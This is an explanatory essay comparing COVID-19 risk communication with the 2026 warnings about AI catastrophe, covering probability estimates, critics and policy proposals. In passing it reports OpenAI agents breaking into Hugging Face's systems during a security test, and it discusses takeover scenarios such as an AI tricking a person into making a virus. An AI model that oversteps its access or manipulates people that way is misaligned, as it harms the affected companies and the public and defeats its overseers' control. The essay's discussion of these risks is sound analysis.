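# Lessons from pandemic and COVID-19 risk communication for AI

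## Pandemic risk communication and the AI warnings compared with it

Risk communication means telling people about a danger so that they can judge it and act on it. The field took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators and companies had to explain nuclear power stations and chemical plants to the people who lived beside them. Public health agencies later took it up for epidemics. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote guidelines urging officials to announce outbreaks early, even with incomplete information, and to tell the public that early information might change. COVID-19 tested that advice worldwide between 2020 and 2023. In September 2026, a mass audience heard researchers and executives at the leading artificial intelligence companies warn that their own technology might cause an AI catastrophe, meaning harm from advanced AI on the scale of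 mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction.

### Informing and persuading

A doctor informs a patient by telling her how many people in a thousand benefit from a drug and how many suffer side effects. He succeeds if she understands the figures, even if she declines the drug. If he has already decided that she should take it and picks the figures most likely to sway her, he is persuading her, and he succeeds only if she takes it.

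Most public health campaigns try both to inform people and to change their behaviour, and few people object when a poster about smoking tries to put them off cigarettes. But the two aims can conflict. An official who fears that the public will panic, or will buy up masks that nurses need, has a reason to say less than she knows or to sound surer than she is. Strategic messaging means choosing what to say by the behaviour it should produce rather than by what the speaker believes. It may save lives in the short run, but how much trust it loses once people notice is still one of the main disputes from COVID-19.

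### Rare dangers and two kinds of error

Both pandemics and AI catastrophe belong to the class of low-probability, high-impact risks: dangers unlikely in any one year whose harm would be very large. Yearly figures make such dangers sound smaller than they are. Suppose that a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.98, and the chance of getting through 25 years in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself 25 times, which is about 0.60. The chance of at least one severe pandemic in 25 years is therefore

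1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that a year without a pandemic doesn't change the chance in the next. Two fast-moving respiratory pandemics in the past 110 years, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19, each killed more than ten million people, so 2% is at least the right order of magnitude. The calculation also shows why giving such warnings is difficult, since someone who correctly warned of a 2% chance every year for 25 years would still have a 60% chance of seeing no such pandemic.

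Familiarity also affects how people judge risk. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*. For example, he said, people think flying is dangerous compared with driving, when it isn't. By this reasoning, the public may fear AI more than the evidence warrants because AI is new and feels out of anyone's control.

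A warner can miss an alarm by staying quiet before a real disaster, or raise a false one that sets off costly precautions against a disaster that never comes. Precautions are measures to limit harm, such as masks, closures and distancing for a virus, or a training pause or required testing for AI. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it comes and nobody has prepared, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. On average, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss would be fifty times the cost, preparing makes sense at any probability above 2%. But at that threshold the disaster fails to arrive 49 times out of 50, and the warner looks foolish each time.

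Real precautions work only partly, and their costs often fall on people other than those they protect, so this calculation alone cannot settle a policy. But it does explain why so much of the dispute over AI is about the probability. If *L* is human extinction, the threshold drops almost to zero. Nearly any precaution then looks justified at nearly any value of *p*, and critics who object have to ask whether that value means anything.

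From the outside, a successful warning can look exactly like a false alarm. If people heed the warning and the disaster doesn't happen, they remember the burden of the precautions but never see the harm that the precautions prevented. This is known as the preparedness paradox. An averted danger looks afterwards as if it had never been serious, as many came to think of the year-2000 computer bug.

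### COVID-19 from January 2020 to May 2023

In the second week of January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus that was causing pneumonia in Wuhan, and on 23 January the Chinese authorities sealed off the city. On 30 January the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alert. Many Western governments did little in February. On 11 March the WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, and within a few weeks governments had told roughly half the world's population to stay at home. American health officials, who had asked the public not to buy masks, recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial on 8 December 2020. The Delta variant drove new waves of illness in 2021, and the far more contagious Omicron variant followed at the end of that year. When the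 WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, countries had reported almost 7 million deaths, and its director-general put the true toll at 20 million or more.

### The AI warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade (IBTimes Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry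 to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him, but President Trump rejected the idea. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported that the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning.

Both researchers made more careful claims than the headlines suggested. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and Hubinger agreed. They fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and Hubinger admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private, a charge familiar from the pandemic.

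Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own over many steps, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. He also wrote that calls to pause AI, which go back to a 2023 open letter, had made little sense at the time because models were then too weak for researchers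 to learn much about the danger from them. Those who signed the letter might answer that a warning has to come early to be useful.

### Objections, and the warnings since

Many critics could not see how the disaster would happen. When pressed for details, Coxon described a synthetic virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. A commentator at GZERO Media, a political news outlet, replied that these are crises but fall well short of the end of civilisation. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News, in a report that ABC7 Los Angeles carried as *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), that shortages of chips and good data would keep a model from improving itself beyond human control. He did take seriously the possibility that one malicious person could use AI to make a biological weapon. The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in an exchange with the blogger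 Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, and that any mind, however clever, has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that his argument needs only the fact that each generation of models is more capable than the last, and the expectation that this trend will eventually pass human ability. Their disagreement is about that expectation, which the July break-in cannot settle.

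Others suspected the speakers' motives. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the statements might reflect marketing pressure before the companies list their shares, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Researcher Warns of Growing AI Safety Risks*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asked why the company winning the race should help write its rules. The suspicion fits Coxon badly, because he told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, as Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. It is harder to dismiss for a chief executive preparing a share sale, though he could profit from a warning and still believe it. From the left, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic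 complained that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from damage AI is doing now.

Critics also objected to the probability estimates themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that such estimates, unlike almost all other forecasts policymakers see, come from no validated model or method. They approve of forecasting in general and do not accuse the forecasters of bad faith, but they worry that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, borrowed a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The test is to tie a prediction to something observable, set a deadline and wait. Harford noted that when the prediction is the death of all humans,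 waiting is "not wholly satisfactory". Even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people to raise the alarm, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

The warnings grew sharper in the autumn. On 11 November, Hinton passed on the view of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, that an AI takeover might come within 18 months (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026, *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*). In the same week, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quoted the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's estimate of "maybe 20%" for severe disruption or death within a year. On Thanksgiving, Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI for serious risks,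 published a letter to his family comparing humanity's chances to a coin toss (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*).

| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | next decade | over 10% | IBTimes Australia |
| Paul Christiano, in September | catastrophic loss of control | three years | 15% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
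| Buck Shlegeris | misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | one year | "maybe 20%" | Wennerberg |
| Nikola Jurkovic | humanity destroyed or disempowered, if there is no substantial slowdown | to the end of 2030 | about 50% | Faisal |
| AI systems that make forecasts, in a project involving Tetlock | AI kills about a billion people | by 2030; by 2050 | under 0.5%; under 5% | Harford |
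| Toby Ord, Oxford researcher, in 2020 | existential catastrophe from a pandemic | 100 years | 1 in 30 | Broad and Metz |

No two rows in the table describe the same event over the same period, and readers who see the figures in separate headlines are unlikely to notice. Hubinger's 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year if the risk were spread evenly, but he thinks today's models are safe in this respect, so nearly all of the risk he estimates must fall in the later years. Differences in definition explain some of the spread, but they can hardly explain the hundredfold gap between Jurkovic and the AI forecasters for roughly the same deadline.

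Tone matters as well as numbers. Wennerberg considers the researchers sincere, but thought Hubinger had announced possible extinction as if it were a fun fact and Shlegeris had obscured it with dry qualifications.

By the end of the year, the people warning about AI also disagreed about what to ask for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called even Anthropic's best standards woefully inadequate. In early December, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, called for a moratorium on training the most advanced models, according to *ИИ може да унищожи човечеството*, a report by the Bulgarian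 outlet Fakti.bg. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, backed him and thought there might be only about six months left to act. Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, disagreed and said people can keep control with suitable rules.

People hold four competing views of what the pandemic can teach us about AI warnings. Some think AI is where COVID-19 was in February 2020, when specialists were already alarmed but most governments had not yet acted. Others think the excesses of the COVID-19 response are being repeated, with frightening forecasts again used to justify drastic measures. A third group thinks the lesson is that experts lost the public's trust by managing the message instead of saying what they knew. A fourth thinks the comparison is misleading, because there is a long record of pandemics to learn from but no record of AI catastrophes.

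## The view that AI warnings today resemble COVID-19 warnings in February 2020

People who compare AI with February 2020 argue that a danger that keeps doubling looks trivial for most of its growth. In their view, the people who work closest to it notice first and sound alarmist to everyone else. Governments, companies and professional bodies wait until most experts agree, and by then the easy remedies no longer work. Anyone who wants to act in time therefore has to act before experts agree, and will seem to be overreacting.

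### What doubling does to a warning

Suppose a country has 100 cases of a new disease and the total doubles every three days, roughly the pace in several Western countries in March 2020. After 15 days it has 3,200 cases, which most people could reasonably ignore. After 30 days the total has doubled ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, to about 102,000 cases. Half of them appeared in the last three days. If the government waits another week to act, it will face about five times as many cases (2^(7/3) ≈ 5).

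The COVID-19 outbreak looked small for weeks. *COVID-19 & Catastrophic Risk*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, begins its chronology with a few dozen patients in Wuhan at the end of December 2019, when perhaps 1,000 people already had the virus. About 7 million people left the city in the first three weeks of January. The United States reported its first case on 21 January, and France reported Europe's first on 24 January. By 1 March, Italy, Iran and South Korea were each reporting thousands of cases. All fifty American states had cases by 17 March, eight weeks after the country's first reported case.

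For AI, the usual counterpart to the case curve is the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. It is the length of task on which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts, where length means how long a skilled person needs to do the task. The horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is nearly eight doublings in 35 months. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have each put the recent pace at a doubling about every four months, or about eightfold growth a year. At the average METR found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months, growth would be a little over threefold a year.

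METR also warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The strongest models had reached that length by then, so the chart cannot show whether the doubling has continued.

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it is growing about forty times more slowly than COVID-19 cases did in March 2020. A one-week delay that month let cases grow fivefold, while AI task length takes just over nine months to grow as much. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how quickly governments can respond. They can close schools within days, but a law requiring tests of AI models may take years to write and bring into force. Defenders of the comparison can fairly argue that AI could advance too fast for lawmakers even at a growth rate that hospitals could have handled easily.

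Doubling is weaker evidence of the hazard itself for AI than it was for the virus. Infections do harm and lead to more infections, so epidemiologists in early 2020 could estimate roughly how many deaths another five doublings would cause. METR measures what AI models can do, mostly on software tasks, and nobody has a formula for converting the ability to do a twelve-hour task, or a hundred-hour one, into a probability of catastrophe.

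### Krakovna's three wasted advantages

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, worked out the most careful version of the comparison during the pandemic's first months. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna 2020) starts from the hope, common among AI researchers, that a slow "takeoff" would be safer than a sudden one. Takeoff is their word for the passage from useful AI to AI that transforms the world.

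A "slow" takeoff in this debate is still very fast. Krakovna used a definition by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means the world economy grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% normally.

A slow AI takeoff should let people learn from trouble with weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered the same three advantages and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

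**Learning from experience.** Governments had learned some useful lessons from SARS and other epidemics that never spread as widely as COVID-19, but these did not carry over well because the new virus behaved differently. Above all, people without symptoms could pass it on. (Krakovna also called it more virulent, though SARS killed a larger share of those it infected.) Krakovna expects the same difficulty with AI, because general AI, a system that can do most of what people can, may differ from earlier systems in ways that defeat the safeguards that worked on them.

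Western governments had at least a month, while the virus was spreading in China, to buy protective equipment and build up testing, but most did neither. Experts had also warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, yet most governments had not stocked up on medical supplies. Krakovna infers that if institutions will not take cheap precautions against a danger that almost everyone recognises and can picture, they are less likely to take them against one as abstract as general AI.

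As late as March 2020, people were calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu", so a timely response meant acting before most people agreed, at the risk of appearing to overreact. Krakovna found it ironic that those who dismissed the danger came across as prudent sceptics, while those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. She expects the same with AI, partly because people stop counting an ability as real intelligence once a machine has it. She also accepts the "no fire alarm" hypothesis, that no single event will make it obvious to everyone at once that it is time to act.

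She thought rapid change might replace incompetent institutions with better ones, but it might also produce chaos in which the old institutions fail before anyone has built new ones. She concluded that unless better institutions exist by the time general AI arrives, it is not clear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

After the Omicron variant appeared, Krakovna added examples. Britain delayed a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", although officials knew that early lockdowns work much better. Britain and Canada imposed travel bans when Omicron was already spreading within their borders. Agreement on masks and on aerosol transmission, in which fine airborne droplets spread the virus, came slowly. Disinfection of surfaces continued in many buildings long after it was clear that surfaces mattered little. She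 also saw the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory as a warning about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and she knew of no significant new effort to ban such experiments.

She was somewhat more hopeful in one of her additions. She thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which suggested to her that institutions might improve with practice, at least on dangers like those they have already faced. Smaller AI disasters might give them similar practice. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an early test, and the result so far is mixed. Within two months it had helped persuade Amodei to call for slower development, but President Trump rejected the idea.

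Krakovna's essay is her own interpretation of events, based on examples she chose. She labelled it "fairly speculative" and noted that governments varied widely in how well they acted on the warnings. Some readers doubted the parallel from the start. Krakovna agreed that it was uncertain and distinguished two time scales that the shorthand "February 2020" combines. The scramble after the virus appeared resembles an AI takeoff lasting months. A slow takeoff lasting years is closer to the period before 2020, when experts were warning about pandemics in general and governments had time to prepare. If takeoff is slow, much of today's AI debate may be more comparable to pandemic warnings in 2015.

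### Warnings from inside the industry

The comparison reached a mass audience in February 2026, when Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant, posted an essay of about 5,000 words on X. Malik (2026), in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, put its views at over 75 million within days, but doubted that many people had read to the end. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version for Fortune, Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long on strange websites, three weeks before the whole world changed. He thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

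Shumer said he was describing what had already happened to him. He would describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours, and return to find that the AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found. He said he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job, and that the same would happen in law, finance, medicine and accounting within one to five years. He thought most people hadn't noticed because they had tried a weak model in 2023 or were using a free version more than a year behind the best. The longer text, *Something Big Is Happening*, also cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which he said was doubling every four to seven months, and claimed that one OpenAI model had helped to create itself.

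He said he wrote because he had been giving friends and relatives a polite version of his views, since the honest one sounded as if he had lost his mind. Coxon made a similar complaint seven months later, accusing senior AI researchers of softening their words for the press.

The essay's evidence is strongest on programming, where Shumer was describing his own work. For other professions he relied mainly on forecasts by people in the industry and on conversations with lawyers, including one managing partner who expected AI to do most of his job before long. Unlike a Wuhan doctor who raised the alarm after seeing sick patients, Shumer inferred the harm from seeing a tool work unusually well. His record also weakened his case. In 2024, as Malik recounts, he announced a model he called the best open-source system in the world, then apologised when independent researchers could not reproduce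 its results. The policy commentators Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, agreed with him about the speed of the tools but called his tone irresponsible. Coogan's *AI Is Not Covid* disputed the pandemic comparison.

Shumer's advice is also odd for someone making a pandemic comparison. He told readers to pay $20 a month for a good model, practise with it for an hour a day and build up savings. He wrote that being early was the biggest advantage they could have. This may be sensible career advice, but it protects the reader without reducing the danger, whereas Krakovna was asking governments to buy masks for everyone.

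OpenAI's Sam Altman has far more influence over events than Shumer. In April 2026, OpenAI held a public discussion with Altman and two colleagues. Its summary gave the same reason for urgency as Krakovna, that society and its institutions need to prepare before they fully feel the changes. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported an interview in early September, days before Coxon resigned, in which Altman promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and predicted that they would be "sobering for everybody".

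A few weeks earlier, Altman had sounded quite different. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports him saying that he had expected the software business to be "up for grabs right away" after GPT-4 in 2023, but was wrong because the economy has so much inertia. People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He was glad of this because it would make the transition smoother, but The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he concluded "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

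Both statements can be true, because the models may improve quickly while companies adopt them slowly. Slow adoption weakens Shumer's version of the comparison more than Krakovna's. Mass job losses require employers to change how they work, which Altman says they are slow to do, but a swarm of agents that breaks into other companies' computers doesn't need anyone to adopt it.

### Matthews on the silence of institutions

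The journalist Dylan Matthews reached a similar view after admitting a mistake. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He was dismayed to find so many of them talking about AI and wrote a critical article for Vox. He reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock, but he saw none of that.

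Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, now calls that inference an error. Most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning, the method behind today's models, would go. Institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or had less reason to attempt it, and he cites COVID-19, when businesses proved "disturbingly unprepared" for rapid change. He now gives more weight to the people who took AI seriously early. Two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate forecasts for 2025 and erred mostly by underestimating AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews put the likely figure at $650–700 billion.

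A made-up example shows how much his change of mind should matter. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new danger is real, and that institutions raise a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. If they would warn early of a real danger 90% of the time, their silence should cut your estimate to about 3%. If they would do so only 30% of the time, their silence should cut it to about 16%. So silence from slow institutions is weak reassurance, but it is not a reason to raise your estimate.

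Matthews has a stake in the question, since he now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major supporter of AI safety research. His trust has limits, though. He doesn't expect AI to produce economic growth of 30% a year, and he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as people whose speculation went badly wrong. The successes he lists are forecasts of AI's progress and of investment in it, which don't show whether AI will kill anyone.

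### What slow institutions add to the probability

Krakovna's argument and Matthews's main point are about how people respond to warnings, not whether a dangerous AI system will exist. They still matter to the calculation in the previous section, where a precaution was worth taking if the probability of disaster *p* exceeded the precaution's cost divided by the loss. We can write *p* = *h* × *r*, where *h* is the chance that companies build an AI system capable of catastrophe and *r* is the chance that institutions moving at their usual pace then fail to prevent a catastrophe.

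The pandemic is evidence about *r*. If Krakovna persuades someone who puts *h* at 2% to raise *r* from 50% to 90%, their probability of disaster, *p*, should rise from 1% to 1.8%. That could justify a precaution that didn't seem worthwhile before. But *p* can never be larger than *h*, however badly institutions behave. A sceptic who thinks *h* is one in a million can agree with everything Krakovna says about masks, variants and wasted months and still see little reason to slow AI down.

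Evidence about *h* has to come from AI itself, such as METR's measurements, Shumer's afternoons away from his computer, and the July break-in. Hostile reactions to a warning aren't evidence about *h* either, because people dismissed the early COVID-19 warnings as overblown but also dismiss warnings that really are overblown.

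## The view that AI warnings repeat the excesses of the COVID-19 response

Many people draw a lesson from the spring of 2020 that is almost the opposite of Krakovna's. In their account, governments did too little in February and far too much from March. Modellers published a worst case, and ministers and journalists took it for a forecast. A small group of epidemiologists advised on what to do, and nobody involved had the job of counting lost schooling or ruined businesses. Anyone who raised those harms seemed to be arguing for letting people die. Officials wrote sweeping rules within days, and some lasted more than a year.

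Someone can believe all of this and still think the virus was dangerous. The complaint is about how frightened governments make decisions, so it applies easily to AI. When people fear extinction, any sacrifice looks small and any doubter looks reckless, so the same pressures should be stronger than they were in 2020.

### Macedo and Lee on the American response

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, Princeton political scientists who call themselves progressives, made the scholarly case against the COVID-19 response in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). In a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, they write that no Western plan for a respiratory pandemic drawn up before 2020 recommended sweeping restrictions. The planners thought the evidence for closures and similar measures was very weak and the costs were certain. Macedo told an audience at Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that the planners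 had also expected politicians to use these measures anyway, to show that they were in charge. Lee blamed the restrictions on the example of Wuhan, which governments followed in "sort of a domino effect", according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2025).

Their critics have not disputed what the plans said, but the planners mostly had influenza in mind. Flu passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves contact tracers little time, while the original strain of the COVID-19 virus took about five. Advice against tracing flu contacts was therefore a poor guide to tracing COVID-19 contacts. Krakovna makes the same point about lessons from earlier epidemics, though in this case the old lesson was to do less.

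Macedo and Lee also say that governments never weighed the costs against the benefits. A British calculation supports their concern. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) finds that any reasonable estimate of the restrictions' cost per year of life saved is well above the £30,000 that the health service's advisers usually accept.

Their third complaint is that Americans could not properly debate any of this. By 17 May 2020, children in 22 European countries had been back at school for three or four weeks, and European education ministers heard there was no sign of a significant rise in infections. Macedo and Lee say major American media ignored or distorted this evidence. They cite a study of 2020 news coverage in which 91% of stories from major American outlets were negative in tone, compared with 54% from major outlets elsewhere.

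### Whether the restrictions saved lives

Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025) reported that Macedo and Lee's book finds no evidence that the restrictions reduced death rates. In a reply to critics in Boston Review, Macedo and Lee claimed only that the benefits remain "unproven", not that the restrictions achieved nothing. Before vaccines arrived, American states with stricter rules had no lower mortality than laxer ones, even after adjustment for age, obesity, urbanisation and insurance cover. Afterwards, Republican states did worse. Macedo and Lee also cited Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel, who ran nearly 100,000 statistical models on data from 181 countries and found no definitive pattern linking government policy to outcomes.

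Adam Gaffney, a critical care doctor who works north of Boston, replied in Boston Review that comparisons between states are of little use, because too many other things affect how many people die. He pointed instead to influenza and other respiratory viruses that spread in the same way as the coronavirus, which almost disappeared in the pandemic's first year. He reasoned that the drop in human contact must have slowed the coronavirus too. One study of blood donors suggested that four in five Americans had still not caught it by May 2021. Nearly everyone caught it in the end, but by then vaccines had made it much less deadly, so on his account the delay saved lives.

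Macedo and Lee answered that the coronavirus did not disappear. Measures strong enough to stop flu might fail against a more contagious virus, or the new virus might have crowded out the old ones. They also noted that people would have kept their distance without orders. Gaffney agrees that much of the distancing was voluntary. This weakens the case for compulsion, but it also means the orders caused only part of the misery.

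Much of the dispute is about what to conclude from the lack of a clear pattern in comparisons between states. Suppose restrictions cut deaths by 10%, while death rates vary between states for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of about 35%. A standard test comparing 25 strict states with 25 lax ones would miss the effect about five times in six. Yet 10% of the half a million deaths the United States had recorded by late February 2021 is 50,000 people. If restrictions had cut deaths by a third, the same test would have found the effect about nine times in ten. The state comparisons are therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit, but they do little to rule out a moderate one.

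Other reviewers split along similar lines. The philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall conceded that school closures did severe harm and that some states wrongly advised people that going to work was safer than going to the beach, but thought it was too early to judge the restrictions as a whole. A critic wrote to Princeton Alumni Weekly that control policies could have averted 300,000 American deaths before vaccines became widely available. The Boston Globe's reviewer, in *The case against Anthony Fauci*, found much of the book convincing but thought that Macedo and Lee sometimes judged the decisions of 2020 with hindsight.

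In *Reflections and Revisionism*, Parmet (2026) questions the idea that a narrow group of experts set policy. Macedo and Lee blame a "laptop class" of professionals who could work from home, but they also document how strongly party politics shaped what each state did. Lee has called governors the most important policymakers of the pandemic. If experts had controlled policy, California and Florida would probably not have had different rules.

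### When a worst case becomes a forecast

The pandemic's best-known worst-case projection came from modellers at Imperial College London. On 16 March 2020 they estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if governments imposed no controls and nobody changed their behaviour, a condition they called unlikely. Many people overlooked the condition and took the totals for a forecast. Critics who also overlooked it later cited the lower death toll as proof that the modellers had been wildly wrong. Nobody can check the projection against the actual death toll, because governments did impose controls and people did change their behaviour. Even with restrictions and vaccines, the United States reported more than 1.1 million deaths.

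AI estimates also get repeated without their conditions. Coxon gave a deadline of the end of this decade but no percentage, while Hubinger's 10% covered the next ten years. Two weeks later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) had combined these into a 10% chance by 2030, which neither had given. In the same article, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz compared two older sets of forecasts. One group put the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, and another put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. Part of that gap comes from the different deadlines and definitions. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer, but that forecasts so far apart provide little information about the world.

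Imperial's modellers at least had inputs that other scientists could measure within weeks, such as how many people each patient infects and what share of patients die, but AI forecasters have no equivalent. Coxon himself said it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they become like religious arguments.

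Her demand is reasonable, and people can meet it by breaking a scenario into steps. Researchers at the think tank RAND did this for nuclear war. They concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments gave AI models a role in launch decisions or if the models gained unauthorised access. Observers can watch for both developments. An engineered plague can be broken into steps in the same way. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making a virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answers that having the parts isn't enough to make a virus, because the sequence, temperature and order all have to be right. Laboratory trials could show how far AI helps people through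 those steps, but not whether an AI would ever try to get a virus made.

### Lind's case for existing law

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, an UnHerd article subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", the political writer Michael Lind (2026) objects mainly to new rules. He argues that there is no "one" AI. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, and thinks it is a mistake to govern it as a single technology. He describes three ways to govern it: existing law with modifications, self-regulation by the industry, and a comprehensive new regime. He favours the first, and notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, both support it although they rarely agree. He doubts self-regulation because most of the successes its defenders cite come from industries that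 can do the public little harm.

Lind's argument is strong for most of what AI does today. A regulator who knows medical devices is better placed to judge a diagnostic program than a new AI agency would be. His argument is weaker for the danger that Coxon and Hubinger describe, which comes from one general system that can do many jobs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, when they weren't serving any sector or customer. American computer-crime law punishes people who break into systems intentionally, and it isn't obvious who intended this break-in. If prosecutors or civil courts can deal with such cases, his claim that modified existing law is enough will be much stronger. Liability also deters companies by making them pay for harm afterwards, which would be impossible after an extinction.

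Relying on existing law doesn't guarantee restraint, either. American governors issued their stay-at-home orders under existing emergency statutes, and the orders were sweeping because those statutes were broad. Anyone worried about a repeat therefore has reason to examine the powers governments already have over AI companies, as well as proposed new ones.

### Pauses that might never end

Gary Bauer, a conservative campaigner, connects the two cases more directly. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), he asked whether the alarm over AI was "this election year's COVID". He thinks Democrats are using the alarm to damage the economy before the midterms. That theory doesn't easily explain why Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, backed Amodei's call to slow down. Bauer's better argument is that slowing down would help China, which he says is six to nine months behind.

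In the Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Roger Bate worries about how governments use emergency powers. He argues that states acting to prevent a catastrophe can describe their failures as necessary and use security to justify secrecy, so they stop learning from mistakes. He sees little in the pandemic to suggest that regulators would resist this.

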